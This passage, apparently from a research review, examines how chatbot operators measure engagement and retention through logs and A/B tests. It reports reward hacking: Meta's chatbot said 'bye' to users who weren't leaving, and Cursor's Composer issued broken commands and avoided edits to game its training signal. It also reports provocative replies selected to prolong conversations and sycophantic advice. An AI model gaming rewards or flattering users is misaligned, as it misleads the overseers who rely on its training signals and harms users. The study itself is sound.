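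It is less certain whether the first sessions create the habit. People who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. The paper attributes much of this difference to early experience, but some people are simply polite. The researchers tried to account for this by giving each user their own baseline in a statistical model, but that doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because early politeness is also a sign of a polite baseline.

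Variety in early wording also predicted how long people kept using the service. The researchers fitted a survival model, which estimates the time until an event, in this case a user's last recorded visit:

log(remaining days of use) = β₀ + β₁ × early variety + random variation

Early variety is the average distance between the wordings of a user's first few sessions, where 0 means they were identical. With four sessions, β₁ was 5.45, so an increase of 0.1 in variety multiplied the expected remaining time by e^0.545, or about 1.7. An increase of 0.1 is large, since the average distance between a user's successive wordings was only about 0.1.

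The paper recommends that operators encourage newcomers to experiment, but it also says that the data can't support causal claims. Someone with many different needs has reasons both to vary their wording and to return. In WildChat, several people sharing an internet address could also look like one user with varied wording and a long history.

The paper also reports on 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4. When they switched, their wording changed about as much as a new user's wording varies at the start. This may be a novelty effect, a temporary change in behaviour because something is new. But they chose when to switch, and may have used GPT-4 for different tasks.

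Novelty can mislead an operator who judges a new version by its first week. If regular users normally visit three times a week, visit five times in the week after a launch, and go back to three within a month, the first week shows a 67% increase that doesn't last. Following the same people for longer would reveal the drop, but averaging over whoever is active each week might not, because new users who are enthusiastic in their first week would keep raising the average.

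### Growth within ChatGPT's cohorts

ChatGPT's users seem to have changed more than Copilot's. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) grouped users into cohorts by when they signed up. Use grew over time within every cohort, although the earliest adopters still used ChatGPT the most. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. More than two thirds of the growth in non-work use came from within cohorts rather than from the arrival of new users with different interests.

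This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Copilot result, because Hicke and Tomlinson measured what individual conversations were like, and a person can have more conversations without conducting them differently. Their data also covered only six months. The shift towards personal use suggests that habits can change over a longer period, or with a different product.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the company's summary of the study, credits the growth within cohorts to better models and to people discovering new uses. A secondhand summary on Slashdot reports that long-term users' daily activity had been flat since June 2025 and that nearly all recent growth came from new sign-ups. Both can be true if growth within cohorts levelled off that summer. The study appeared in September, so the plateau had lasted about three months at most, and many students were on holiday for much of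 that time.

Grouping users by sign-up date prevents newcomers from changing an older cohort's average, but it doesn't prevent survivorship bias. Suppose 100 people join together, of whom 60 send 2 messages a day and 40 send 10, for an average of 5.2. If half the light users leave and nobody else changes, the average among the remaining 70 rises by 26% to about 6.6, even though the cohort's total falls from 520 messages a day to 460. An analyst should therefore divide the total by everyone who joined as well as by those still active.

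Cohort charts also make it hard to tell why use has grown, because three explanations are tied together:

calendar date = sign-up date + time since sign-up

For people who signed up for ChatGPT in January 2024, the twelfth month of membership is December 2024. If they use it more by then, they may have learned what it is good for, or OpenAI may have released a better model. Comparing people who signed up in different months helps explain sudden changes, because a new model should raise every cohort's use on the same date, whereas learning should raise it after the same length of membership. Gradual trends are harder to explain, because steady learning and steady product improvement can produce the same pattern of use.

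### Long sessions and frequent visits in Zo's logs

Logs from Microsoft's Zo, a companion chatbot that ran from 2016 to 2019, provide some evidence on whether the people who stay longest also return most. Zo had the persona of a 21-year-old woman and chatted with over a million people. In *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, Brinkman and Grudin (2024) studied the complete logs of 2,000 of these people, 500 from each of four messaging services. They balanced the sample across levels of activity, so it doesn't represent Zo's typical user. They counted a new session after a gap of more than 30 minutes.

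The 10% of users with the most sessions had shorter sessions than average, and the 10% with the longest sessions had fewer sessions. This is roughly the reverse of the content platform described earlier, where people came back sooner after longer sessions. Brinkman and Grudin ask whether a chatbot should encourage long conversations if this means people stop using it sooner, but they say correlational data can't fully answer the question.

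One possible cause is Zo's poor memory. People who had confided in it at length found that it remembered nothing the next day, which might have discouraged them from returning. The two measures may also reflect different users, some who wanted a quick daily greeting and others who wanted one long evening of entertainment.

Part of the pattern may be statistical. A single 60-turn session gives a user an average session length of 60, but a user with 20 sessions needs 1,200 turns in total to reach that average. Averages over one or two sessions vary much more than averages over twenty, so people with few sessions will tend to fill the top tenth for length even if length has no effect on return. This could explain why users with very long sessions had few of them, but not why the most frequent visitors had short ones.

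The pattern also changes when users are grouped by their reason for talking to Zo. Panels of three to seven judges read each log and chose a main motivation. The first three judges agreed on only 20% of users, so the categories are rough. Brinkman and Grudin left out the 26% of users who had tried Zo only briefly, so the table describes people who had already found some reason to continue.

| Main motivation | Average number of sessions | Average turns per session |
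|---|---|---|
| Friendship | 12.2 | 22.8 |
| Treating Zo as a girlfriend | 10.2 | 40.4 |
| Trolling | 4.7 | 18.9 |
| Verbal abuse | 4.6 | 12.3 |
| General conversation | 4.0 | 17.7 |
| Testing what Zo could do | 3.4 | 21.1 |
| Games and other built-in skills | 3.3 | 7.5 |

The people who wanted friendship or a girlfriend had more and longer sessions than general conversationalists. As with the Alexa Prize ratings, a pattern across groups can differ from the pattern across individuals. The girlfriend figures come from only about 30 people.

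Trolls, who were trying to make Zo produce something offensive, had slightly more and longer sessions than people who wanted ordinary conversation. In one six-day attack, over 900 people sent Zo almost 200,000 messages. An operator who judged Zo by message volume would have counted the attack as a success. Some abusive users kept swearing at Zo even while it refused to reply, and Brinkman and Grudin concluded that these users' high activity seemed unrelated to what Zo could do.

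Zo's team released a new game or other skill every week and expected this to bring people back. A few users returned for particular games, but those who mainly used skills had the fewest and shortest sessions. Brinkman and Grudin don't conclude that the games drove people away, since people less interested in talking to Zo may have preferred the games from the start.

### Which kinds of reply went with retention

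Zo's logs cover different people using one agent. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Secrets of Engaging Conversations*, compared different models on a platform where people role-play with invented characters. They found 53 pairs of models in which one retained more users than the other on at least six days out of seven, with at least 140 new users per model each day. They then took 1,000 conversations from each model and measured nine features of the characters' replies. The sample included 37,752 users.

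| Went with higher retention | No significant relationship |
|---|---|
| Longer replies | Varied vocabulary |
| Descriptions of actions and surroundings | Agreement with the facts of the character's life |
| Expressing personal feelings and opinions | Empathy |
| Agreement with the character's personality | Taking the initiative |
| Repetition between successive replies | |

Reply length had the strongest relationship with retention, and replies from some of the better-retaining models averaged over 100 words. The result for repetition surprised Zhang and colleagues. In the examples they read, the repeated parts were mostly descriptions of the scene, while the dialogue changed. They suggest that the repeated descriptions kept the imagined world consistent.

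The platform assigned users to models through A/B tests, so differences in retention are fairly good evidence about the models but much weaker evidence about any single feature. This is because the models differed in their underlying systems and training, and a model that writes longer replies also has more room to describe actions and express opinions. Zhang and colleagues examined the features one at a time and warn that the relationships may not be causal.

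In some of the 53 pairs, the two models may have been equally good. If each day is like a coin toss, one of two equally good models will win at least six of seven days 12.5% of the time. Including such pairs makes real relationships harder to detect, so the right-hand column is less certain than it looks.

The result for factual consistency is particularly weak. GPT-4 scored it from 100 short excerpts per model, and only about 14% of excerpts mentioned any facts about the character's life. The contradictions were often minor, and users willingly invented new facts. A factual error could matter far more to someone asking a general assistant about medicine.

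Empathy is also hard to judge in role-play because, as Zhang and colleagues noted, users might pretend to be upset as part of the story and want a cold reply from a villain. The study therefore doesn't show that empathy is unimportant when people really are upset. Still, its results show that selecting role-play models by retention could leave an operator with longer replies and no improvement in empathy or factual consistency.

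### Romantic messages and delusional conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* studies 391,562 messages from 19 people whose long conversations with chatbots went badly wrong. Some believed that they had discovered new physics or that the chatbot was conscious, and one died by suicide while messaging it. The researchers found participants through a support group, journalists, and a survey for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, and excluded logs without signs of delusion.

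A language model labelled each message for 28 themes, such as suicidal thoughts or a chatbot's claim to be sentient. The labels for romantic interest were fairly reliable. In a small check, most human raters agreed with the label on 11 of the 12 chatbot messages the model had flagged and 9 of the 12 user messages.

To relate these themes to conversation length, the researchers treated every message as a data point and fitted a regression:

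log(messages remaining) = a + b × (1 if the message has the theme, 0 if not) + c × relative position + error

The outcome is a logarithm, so e^b shows how many times as long the remaining conversation was after a message with the theme. A b of 0.69 means twice as long, and b was higher than that for romantic messages from either side. The researchers also adjusted the margins of error because messages from the same person aren't independent.

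Controlling for relative position makes the result less informative than it sounds. If relative position is the fraction p of the conversation that has already passed, as the term suggests, then a conversation of n messages has n × (1 − p) remaining, which at any given p depends only on n. The regression would then mainly show that romantic messages occur in longer conversations, including those that were already long before any romance began.

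For example, one conversation might run to 1,000 messages, with the first romantic message at number 500, and another to 100 messages with no romance. Halfway through, the first has 500 messages left and the second has 50. The regression would count this as ten times as much conversation after romance, even though the first conversation had already run for 499 messages without it. A better comparison would use only conversations that reached, say, 50 messages, and check whether those with romance at that point lasted longer.

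Even that comparison couldn't establish a cause. A lonely user with a free evening may be more likely both to express affection and to keep talking. Some participants may also have had long conversations whatever the subject, and adjusting the margins of error doesn't correct for that. One person contributed 31% of the messages, so the estimates depend heavily on a few people.

The paper mostly acknowledges these limits. It says that romantic messages could promote excessive use or result from it, and calls for research on causes. But its conclusion goes further than the evidence by stating that such themes "promoted extremely long conversations".

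Everyone recruited for the study had delusional conversations, and there was no comparison group of people who exchanged affectionate messages with a chatbot and came to no harm. The logs therefore can't show how often romance leads to delusion or whether heavy use harms people. Randomised studies are better suited to testing whether heavy use causes harm.

The median length of the participants' 4,761 conversations was 14 messages, not far above the median of ten among ordinary users of Chai, but the longest had 5,067. An operator who looked only at the median would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

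## Live experiments that optimise for length and return

Large logs leave cause and effect uncertain because users and operators, not researchers, decide who gets which features. On the role-play platform with daily login rewards, conversations with images or audio averaged 29.0 turns and had 13.9% next-day retention, compared with 15.8 turns and 10.5% for text-only conversations. Zhang and colleagues concluded that images and audio make users more engaged. But the platform chose when to send an image partly by how far the conversation had gone, so longer conversations would have contained more images even if users ignored them. Users could also ask for images or voice calls, and keen users probably asked more often.

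An A/B test avoids this problem. If the platform had picked half its users at random and never sent them images, the two groups would have started out alike on average, even in things the logs don't record, such as loneliness or free time. Any difference in conversation length or return rate too large to be chance would then be an effect of the images.

Random assignment shows that a change in the agent caused a change in behaviour, but not that users are better off. The Bing bug came from an A/B test, so the poor search results almost certainly caused the extra searching, but the people who searched more were worse off. OpenAI ran into a similar problem with its A/B tests of a ChatGPT update in April 2025.

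Kohavi and colleagues compare the bug's gains to those of a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere. That is why they preferred to track sessions per user. In another of their experiments, a different bug gave one group of users a very bad experience, and the group hadn't fully recovered three months later. Such lasting effects can distort the next test if the operator reuses the same groups, so they recommend drawing new random groups for every experiment.

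### How Chai selected replies

Chai Research, the company behind the Chai app, ran a series of live tests to try to make conversations longer and bring more people back. Its chatbot was GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Irvine and colleagues had trained it further on novels, because training on ordinary conversations made it bland. They then added a second, smaller model to choose among the chatbot's replies, without changing the chatbot itself.

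They first labelled millions of old replies as good (1) or bad (0) according to what the user did next. One scheme counted a reply as good if the user kept talking, and another if the user didn't ask for a new version. A third required both. Suppose a conversation has five replies, and the user regenerates the third and leaves after the fifth. The labels are:

| A reply is good if the user... | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
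|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| continued | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| did not regenerate it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| did both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The continuation scheme counts the last reply in a conversation as bad, even if the user had said goodnight and the chatbot had wished them sweet dreams. Irvine and colleagues also tried requiring two, four or eight further messages from the user before a reply counted as good. Requiring two worked better than requiring one, but higher numbers brought no further benefit.

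Next, they used these labels to train reward models, which score replies. Each model took the most recent part of the conversation and a candidate reply as input, and estimated the probability that the reply's label would be 1. The models were versions of GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI.

In the live product, the chatbot wrote four replies to each message, the reward model scored them, and the user saw only the one with the highest score. Choosing from sixteen replies instead of four increased conversation length by a further 14%, but quadrupled the computation needed to generate them.

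### Chai's length and retention tests

For the length tests, Irvine and colleagues drew random groups from new and existing users and tracked them for about 12 hours, or longer if a group had fewer than 20,000 sessions. With 12 million training examples, the continuation labels raised mean conversation length by 51% and the regeneration labels by 21%. The largest gain given in the abstract is 70%. Each tenfold increase in examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain.

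Star ratings were much less useful as labels, and training on them raised conversation length by at most 10%. One likely reason is that 84% of ratings were the maximum of four stars, which left few examples of bad replies to learn from.

Irvine and colleagues also found that delaying every reply by one second reduced mean conversation length by 3%, and a two-second delay reduced it by 6%. A test that compares a slow model with a fast one therefore measures the effect of speed as well as the quality of the replies.

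The retention tests took 30 days and used only new users, with at least 10,000 in each group. One of them compared the three labelling schemes with the same chatbot without a reward model:

| A reply is good if the user... | Conversation length | Regeneration rate | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| continued | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| did not regenerate it | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| did both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

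The version with the longest conversations had the smallest gain in retention. The regeneration labels barely changed conversation length but brought back about twice as many extra users as the continuation labels. The margin of error for each retention figure is about 4.5 points, so the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is probably real, but the gap between 24.7% and 30.3% could easily be due to chance.

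Across the three versions in this table, conversation length was a poor predictor of retention. The version with the 30.3% retention gain had conversations only 16.8% longer, so the table doesn't support the abstract's claim that the 70% increase in length "translates to" a retention gain of more than 30%.

At Chai, Irvine and colleagues normally ran a retention test only if a new reward model had beaten the previous best on conversation length. A version with a length gain of 3.6% would have failed the length test, so they would not have learned that it was good at bringing people back.

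The test can't show why the regeneration labels did so well. The regeneration rate fell by about the same amount in all three groups, so it can't explain the difference. One possibility is that people who regenerate a reply are objecting to that reply, whereas people who stop talking may have unrelated reasons, such as needing to sleep. Another is that the continuation labels favoured replies that got people to send one more message without making them glad they had come, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' account of moreish content.

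Irvine and colleagues describe engagement and entertainment as the critical property of a social chatbot. If they are right, conversation length and return rate are close to being the goal. But their tests don't show whether the users who came back were happier, less lonely or sleeping worse than those who left.

### Chai's blended chatbot and the retention curve

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Blending Is All You Need*, reported a later 30-day test on Chai. For each reply, their "blended" chatbot picked at random one of three models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. Each model saw the whole conversation, including the others' replies, so the models could influence one another. On day 20, the blend had higher retention and engagement than any of its three models or OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the paper puts at 175 billion parameters.

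This is evidence that Chai's users came back more often to the blend, and the paper also presents it as evidence of higher-quality conversations. But Lu and colleagues had trained the three small models further on conversations and given each a reward model of the kind described above. They could use GPT-3.5 only through OpenAI's paid interface, and they don't describe adapting it in the same way. The comparison is therefore partly between a product tuned for this audience and one that wasn't. It also didn't test which chatbot would be better at other tasks, such as giving tax advice. The paper's text gives the size of each group as at least 10,000 users, but a chart caption gives 5,000.

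The paper also describes how retention falls over time:

retention on day k = retention on day 1 × k^β

Here β is a negative number, and the closer it is to zero, the more slowly users drift away. Dividing one version's curve by another's and taking logarithms gives a straight line:

log(ratio of retention on day k) = log(ratio on day 1) + (difference in β) × log(k)

Two versions can therefore differ in how many users they keep at first and in how fast they lose those users later. For example, version A might start at 40% retention with a β of −0.5, and version B at 32% with a β of −0.4.

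| | Day 1 | Day 7 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 40.0% | 15.1% | 7.3% |
| Version B | 32.0% | 14.7% | 8.2% |

A one-week test would favour A, but B overtakes it after the ninth day. Lu and colleagues found something similar with Vicuna, one of the three small models. It lost users more slowly than the blend but started from a lower level, and they thought it would take a long time to catch up.

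The earlier Chai results also fit this curve, because the reward models' percentage gains in retention grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of days. Irvine and colleagues took this to mean that retention falls exponentially, but an exponential fall would make the gains grow faster. On the curve above, the gap between two versions widens about as much between days 5 and 25 as between days 1 and 5. If the curve holds, most of the information a 30-day test can provide about the rate of loss is therefore available in the first couple of weeks.

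### What selecting for a response did to BlenderBot

Chai's tests measured how long people stayed, but not which kinds of reply kept them there. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million user messages to BlenderBot, a research chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022, to train classifiers that predicted how a user would respond to a given reply. One predicted whether the user would write back. Others predicted whether the response would be long, or would sound positive or joyful. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and a classifier picked the one it scored highest.

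In this study, five crowdworkers compared each selected reply with BlenderBot's ordinary reply to the same message and voted on which was better. BlenderBot's users never saw the selected replies, so the study can't show whether they would have stayed longer or returned more often. The language model GPT-3.5 judged whether replies were controversial or unfriendly, and Pang and colleagues report that its labels matched their own more than 90% of the time.

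The "lead" in the table is the percentage of comparisons that the selected reply won minus the percentage it lost.

| Selected because the user was likely to... | Lead | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ordinary replies) | – | 17% | 9% |
| write back | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| write at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
| respond positively, in at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% |
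| respond joyfully, in at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

Selecting for "the user wrote back" made replies more controversial, and crowdworkers did not judge them to be better. Pang and colleagues suggest that such replies may provoke the user into answering once more. Selecting for joy halved the share of controversial replies and won more comparisons than it lost. But Pang and colleagues point out that a chatbot that avoids controversy may steer people away from serious subjects such as injustice or bad news.

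The samples were small. The rise from 17% to 24.5% is from 34 to 49 replies out of 200, which falls just short of the usual standard for significance if the two sets of replies are independent. The drop to 17 replies with the joy signal is clearer. The crowdworkers made only 100 comparisons for the "write back" signal, so a modest advantage or disadvantage could have gone unnoticed.

The users who write the longest responses are not necessarily the happiest, because people write at length when they are annoyed as well as when a conversation interests them. Selecting for messages of at least 20 words gave the largest lead but also made unfriendly replies more common.

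Pang and colleagues also tried to predict how much longer the conversation would last, but gave up because their classifiers were right less than 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A single reply evidently contains little information about whether the user will still be there ten messages later, and probably even less about whether they will return next week.

Chai's conversations may have got longer because its replies became more provocative, but the two studies together don't establish this. Chai's users wanted role-play and companionship, and nobody has published the same analysis of Chai's selected replies. Both studies used models far weaker than today's, so their exact percentages are mainly of historical interest.

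### Training on heart reactions at Meta

Training on users' reactions has since reached products with much larger audiences. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* how Meta trained a model to predict these hearts, which only about one reply in a thousand gets. They call the hearts an implicit signal, although a user who leaves one is giving deliberate feedback.

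Chai used its reward model to choose among finished replies, whereas Meta used its heart predictor to change the chatbot itself through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of whatever scores well. Two other reward models scored helpfulness and safety. Han and colleagues trained three versions that differed only in how much weight the heart predictor's score received, then randomly assigned live users to them.

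| Weight on hearts | Hearts from live users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot received more hearts, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and casual company. Its replies became less helpful, at least as measured by the helpfulness model, and the safety score fell in both versions. The chatbot also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks.

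The goodbyes are reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one in the training data. The most heavily trained version learned to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving. When one user typed gibberish several times, it wished them well and repeatedly said "bye".

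Chai's continuation labels would have rewarded the agent for prolonging conversations, because they count a reply as bad when the user leaves after it. The other signal rewards the agent for ending conversations, though both sound like reasonable signs of a satisfied user.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with users returning. They measured whether new users were active between days 8 and 14, controlling for factors such as how many messages each user sent on the first day. A 10-percentage-point increase in a user's heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down.

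This is a correlation, and it is very small next to the changes that training produced. A 28% rise from 0.1% of replies is a rise of 0.028 percentage points. If the heart ratio is the share of a user's replies that got a heart, and if hearts really caused people to return, that rise would increase the odds of returning by about 0.02%. Training may also have affected return in other ways, since a more cheerful or less helpful chatbot could attract or repel people whether or not they use the heart button. The heart rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether training raised or lowered return.

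Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the heart predictor's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta later saw in live tests. Han and colleagues warn that retention can be much harder to model than hearts. Users give a heart to one particular reply, but their decision to come back next week may depend on dozens of replies and on what else happens that week.

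### Edits, interruptions and complaints

Developers of coding assistants have better outcomes to measure, because the log can show what happened to the agent's work. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports tests of a tool that suggests changes while a programmer types. Microsoft's team counted accepted, dismissed and ignored suggestions, as well as how many accepted characters were still there 30 seconds and five minutes later. It measured return as the share of users who accepted a suggestion on at least two different days.

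Each of these measures can be misleading on its own. Showing more suggestions may raise the number accepted but also interrupt people more often, so the team required a new model to improve its target measure without a significant loss on the others. Dismissals also depend on how the editor displays suggestions. When the team stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions a second time, dismissals per user fell by 22.4% with the model unchanged. A later test of a new model with new display settings reduced them by 10.1%, but that result was no longer significant after correction for the number of measures examined.

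Cursor, a company that makes a rival code editor, trains directly on such signals. Its Tab feature also suggests the next edit, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

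0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After training with a more complicated version of this reward, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the main benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions. Chatbots can't easily copy this approach, because someone who asks a question expects an answer.

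Cursor checks whether edits made by Composer, its coding agent, stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes an A/B test in which training on users' responses made edits 2.28% more likely to persist and reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13%. The new version was also about 10% faster, which may account for some of the improvement.

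Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its training. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the agent had issued a broken command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. In that case, a fall in complaints would have been misleading. Cursor noticed the problem because Composer was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward.

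An average across all requests can also understate how much a change helps the requests it affects. Cursor announced in November 2025 that its agent improved with semantic search, which finds code by its meaning rather than its exact wording. AI Engineer, a conference organiser, reports that in the live test, users kept 2.6% more of the agent's code in large projects with the search on, and sent 2.2% more dissatisfied follow-ups with it off. It points out that the search makes little difference to many requests. If only one request in ten needed it, a 2.6% gain overall would mean a gain of about 26% on those requests.

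For some outcomes, it is unclear whether a higher or lower figure is better. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (Zhang, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google Labs agent that designs app screens from a written description. The new version planned several visual styles before choosing one, so that its designs would vary more. About 41% of projects lasted a single session with each version, and the researchers declined to say which direction would be an improvement, since a single visit can mean immediate success or early abandonment. They also used a language model to flag messages that asked the agent to fix or redo something. The rate of these corrections was 37.9% with the old version and 38.1% with the new one, but nobody had checked the flags against human judgements.

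### Why retention tests are slow and need many users

To measure a version's day-30 return rate, a company has to keep each user on that version for a month, which fits badly with how companies now develop agents. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, or up to 144 versions in 30 days. If a user receives each new version and comes back at the end of the month, Cursor can't tell which version led them to return.

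The rest of the product also changes during a long test. Google replaced the model that generated the designs midway through the 54-day Google Labs test. Server errors in the control group fell from 1.3% of requests to 0.3%, a far larger change than any effect of the new planning step. The two groups could still be compared only because both got the new model at the same time.

Stopping a test early is risky because the first results vary so much. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that even when a change has no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range expected after three weeks. As more data arrive, the estimate drifts back towards zero, and the people who built the feature may mistake this for users coming to like it. In the Google Labs test, a rise in the correction rate seen after nine days had disappeared by the end.

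A rough formula gives the number of users needed to compare two retention rates:

users per group ≈ 16 × r × (1 − r) ÷ d²

Here r is the current retention rate and d is the difference to detect, both as fractions. The 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 10% of new users are active on day 30:

| Improvement in retention | Users needed per group |
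|---|---|
| From 10% to 13% | 1,600 |
| From 10% to 11% | 14,400 |
| From 10% to 10.2% | 360,000 |

If Chai's day-30 retention was around 10%, it could reliably detect relative gains of about 12% or more with groups of 10,000 users. That was enough for a chatbot with a lot of room for improvement. For a mature product, a 2% gain might be worthwhile, but detecting it would take 36 times as many users.

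Running a test for longer doesn't always make up for having too few users. Kohavi and colleagues found that the margin of error for sessions per user hardly shrank over a month, even though new users kept joining. The gap between heavy and light users widened as their sessions accumulated, which offset the precision gained from the larger sample. Kohavi and colleagues advise putting more users into the test each day instead.

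Counting messages instead of people can make a test look much more precise than it is. The Google Labs test covered 3.39 million tasks, and users gave 430 thumbs down to the old version and 366 to the new one. If every rating were independent, this fall would be statistically significant, with a plausible range of roughly 2% to 26%. But one irritated person can leave several ratings, and when the platform calculated its margin of error from groups of users, the range ran from a 33.5% fall to a 3.7% rise.

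Meta's 9.7% increase in hearts has this weakness. Han and colleagues assigned users at random but calculated significance as if each of the million prompts per group came from a different person. This gave a p-value of 0.034, just under the 0.05 threshold. The result would no longer be significant if repeated use by the same people raised the true variance by about 17%, and in the Google Labs data the variance was about two and a half times what independent ratings would give. The 28% increase would still be significant after a correction of that size.

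Small tests also can't reliably rule out harm. The Copilot team found no significant change in return or in retained code when it merged two of its older models, but it cautioned that this doesn't show the old and new systems are equivalent. With 10,000 users per group, a test would miss a fall in retention from 10% to 9.5% almost four times out of five.

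## Controlled studies that measure how users fare

Live experiments don't measure whether users are better off, and some developers say so. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes a model that predicts engagement, including whether a user will return within six hours. The model's developers use it only to choose which versions to test live, because engagement is "not a measure of whether an interaction was good for the person".

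To measure how users fare, researchers recruit people, assign them to different chatbots, and ask about their lives as well as counting their messages. They often report the differences between groups in units of standard deviation (SD), where 0.2 SD is conventionally a small effect and 0.8 SD a large one.

### Time spent with ChatGPT

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran one of the largest of these trials, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. Each group combined one way of talking to ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) with one type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

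They didn't assign the amount of time people spent beyond the minimum. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. People who spent more time ended the month worse off on all four main measures, after adjustment for their starting scores, age and gender:

| Outcome | Scale | Coefficient for daily time |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0–5 | −0.05 |
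| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1–5 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | 1–5 | +0.04 |

If each coefficient is the change per extra minute a day, someone who used ChatGPT for ten minutes more a day than another participant would end up about 0.3 points lonelier and one point more dependent. But these are correlations, even though the trial was randomised. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for loneliness on day one wouldn't correct for that.

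The random assignment offers a rough check on whether time caused the harm. People assigned the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 4.4 for people assigned text. If every extra minute added 0.10 points of dependence, the voice group should have been about 0.18 points more dependent. In their revised version, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects from any assigned condition. This is weak evidence against a large effect of time, since 1.8 minutes is a small difference and the voice might have had benefits that offset the harm from extra time.

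The original version reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same time. That comparison is hard to interpret because voice itself changed how much time people spent. Ten minutes a day was more unusual for a text user than for a voice user, so matching on time compares different kinds of people.

Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole trial, but Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they couldn't rule out holidays or the season as the cause. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial recruited 2,539 people, which means only 39% completed it. Those who did were paid $100, so their daily visits don't show whether they wanted to return.

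Phang and colleagues separately analyzed ordinary ChatGPT use. They used software to label over 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as seeking support or using pet names, and 4,076 users answered a short survey. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's advanced voice mode with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

The power users' conversations contained more of every kind of cue, in some cases more than twice as many. Most power users still rarely triggered the labels, but a few did in over half of their conversations. An average across all users would therefore hide most of the emotional use. The log analysis didn't measure anyone's loneliness or social life, so it doesn't confirm the trial's findings on either. Phang and colleagues note that they also couldn't tell whether a rise in a person's emotional use came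 from the chatbot or from events in their life.

### Advice that takes the user's side

The MIT trial did not assign how long participants spent with the chatbot, so time spent is a poor guide to harm there. Experiments on sycophancy avoid this problem by assigning the chatbot's behaviour. Sycophancy is an agent's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

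*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict taken from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns.

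After the live conversations, people whose chatbot had taken their side differed from the others in four ways, all on seven-point scales:

| Question | Difference |
|---|---|
| How far were you in the right? | +1.03 |
| Are you willing to apologise, make amends or change? | −0.49 |
| How good were the replies? | +0.46 |
| How likely are you to use this model again for similar questions? | +0.61 |

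The effects on judgement were larger in the imagined conflicts. Participants there also wrote a message to the other person, and 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one.

So an operator who asked people about quality or their plans to return would have preferred the version that made users less willing to repair a conflict. Every conversation had eight turns, so the experiment can't show whether flattery makes people talk longer.

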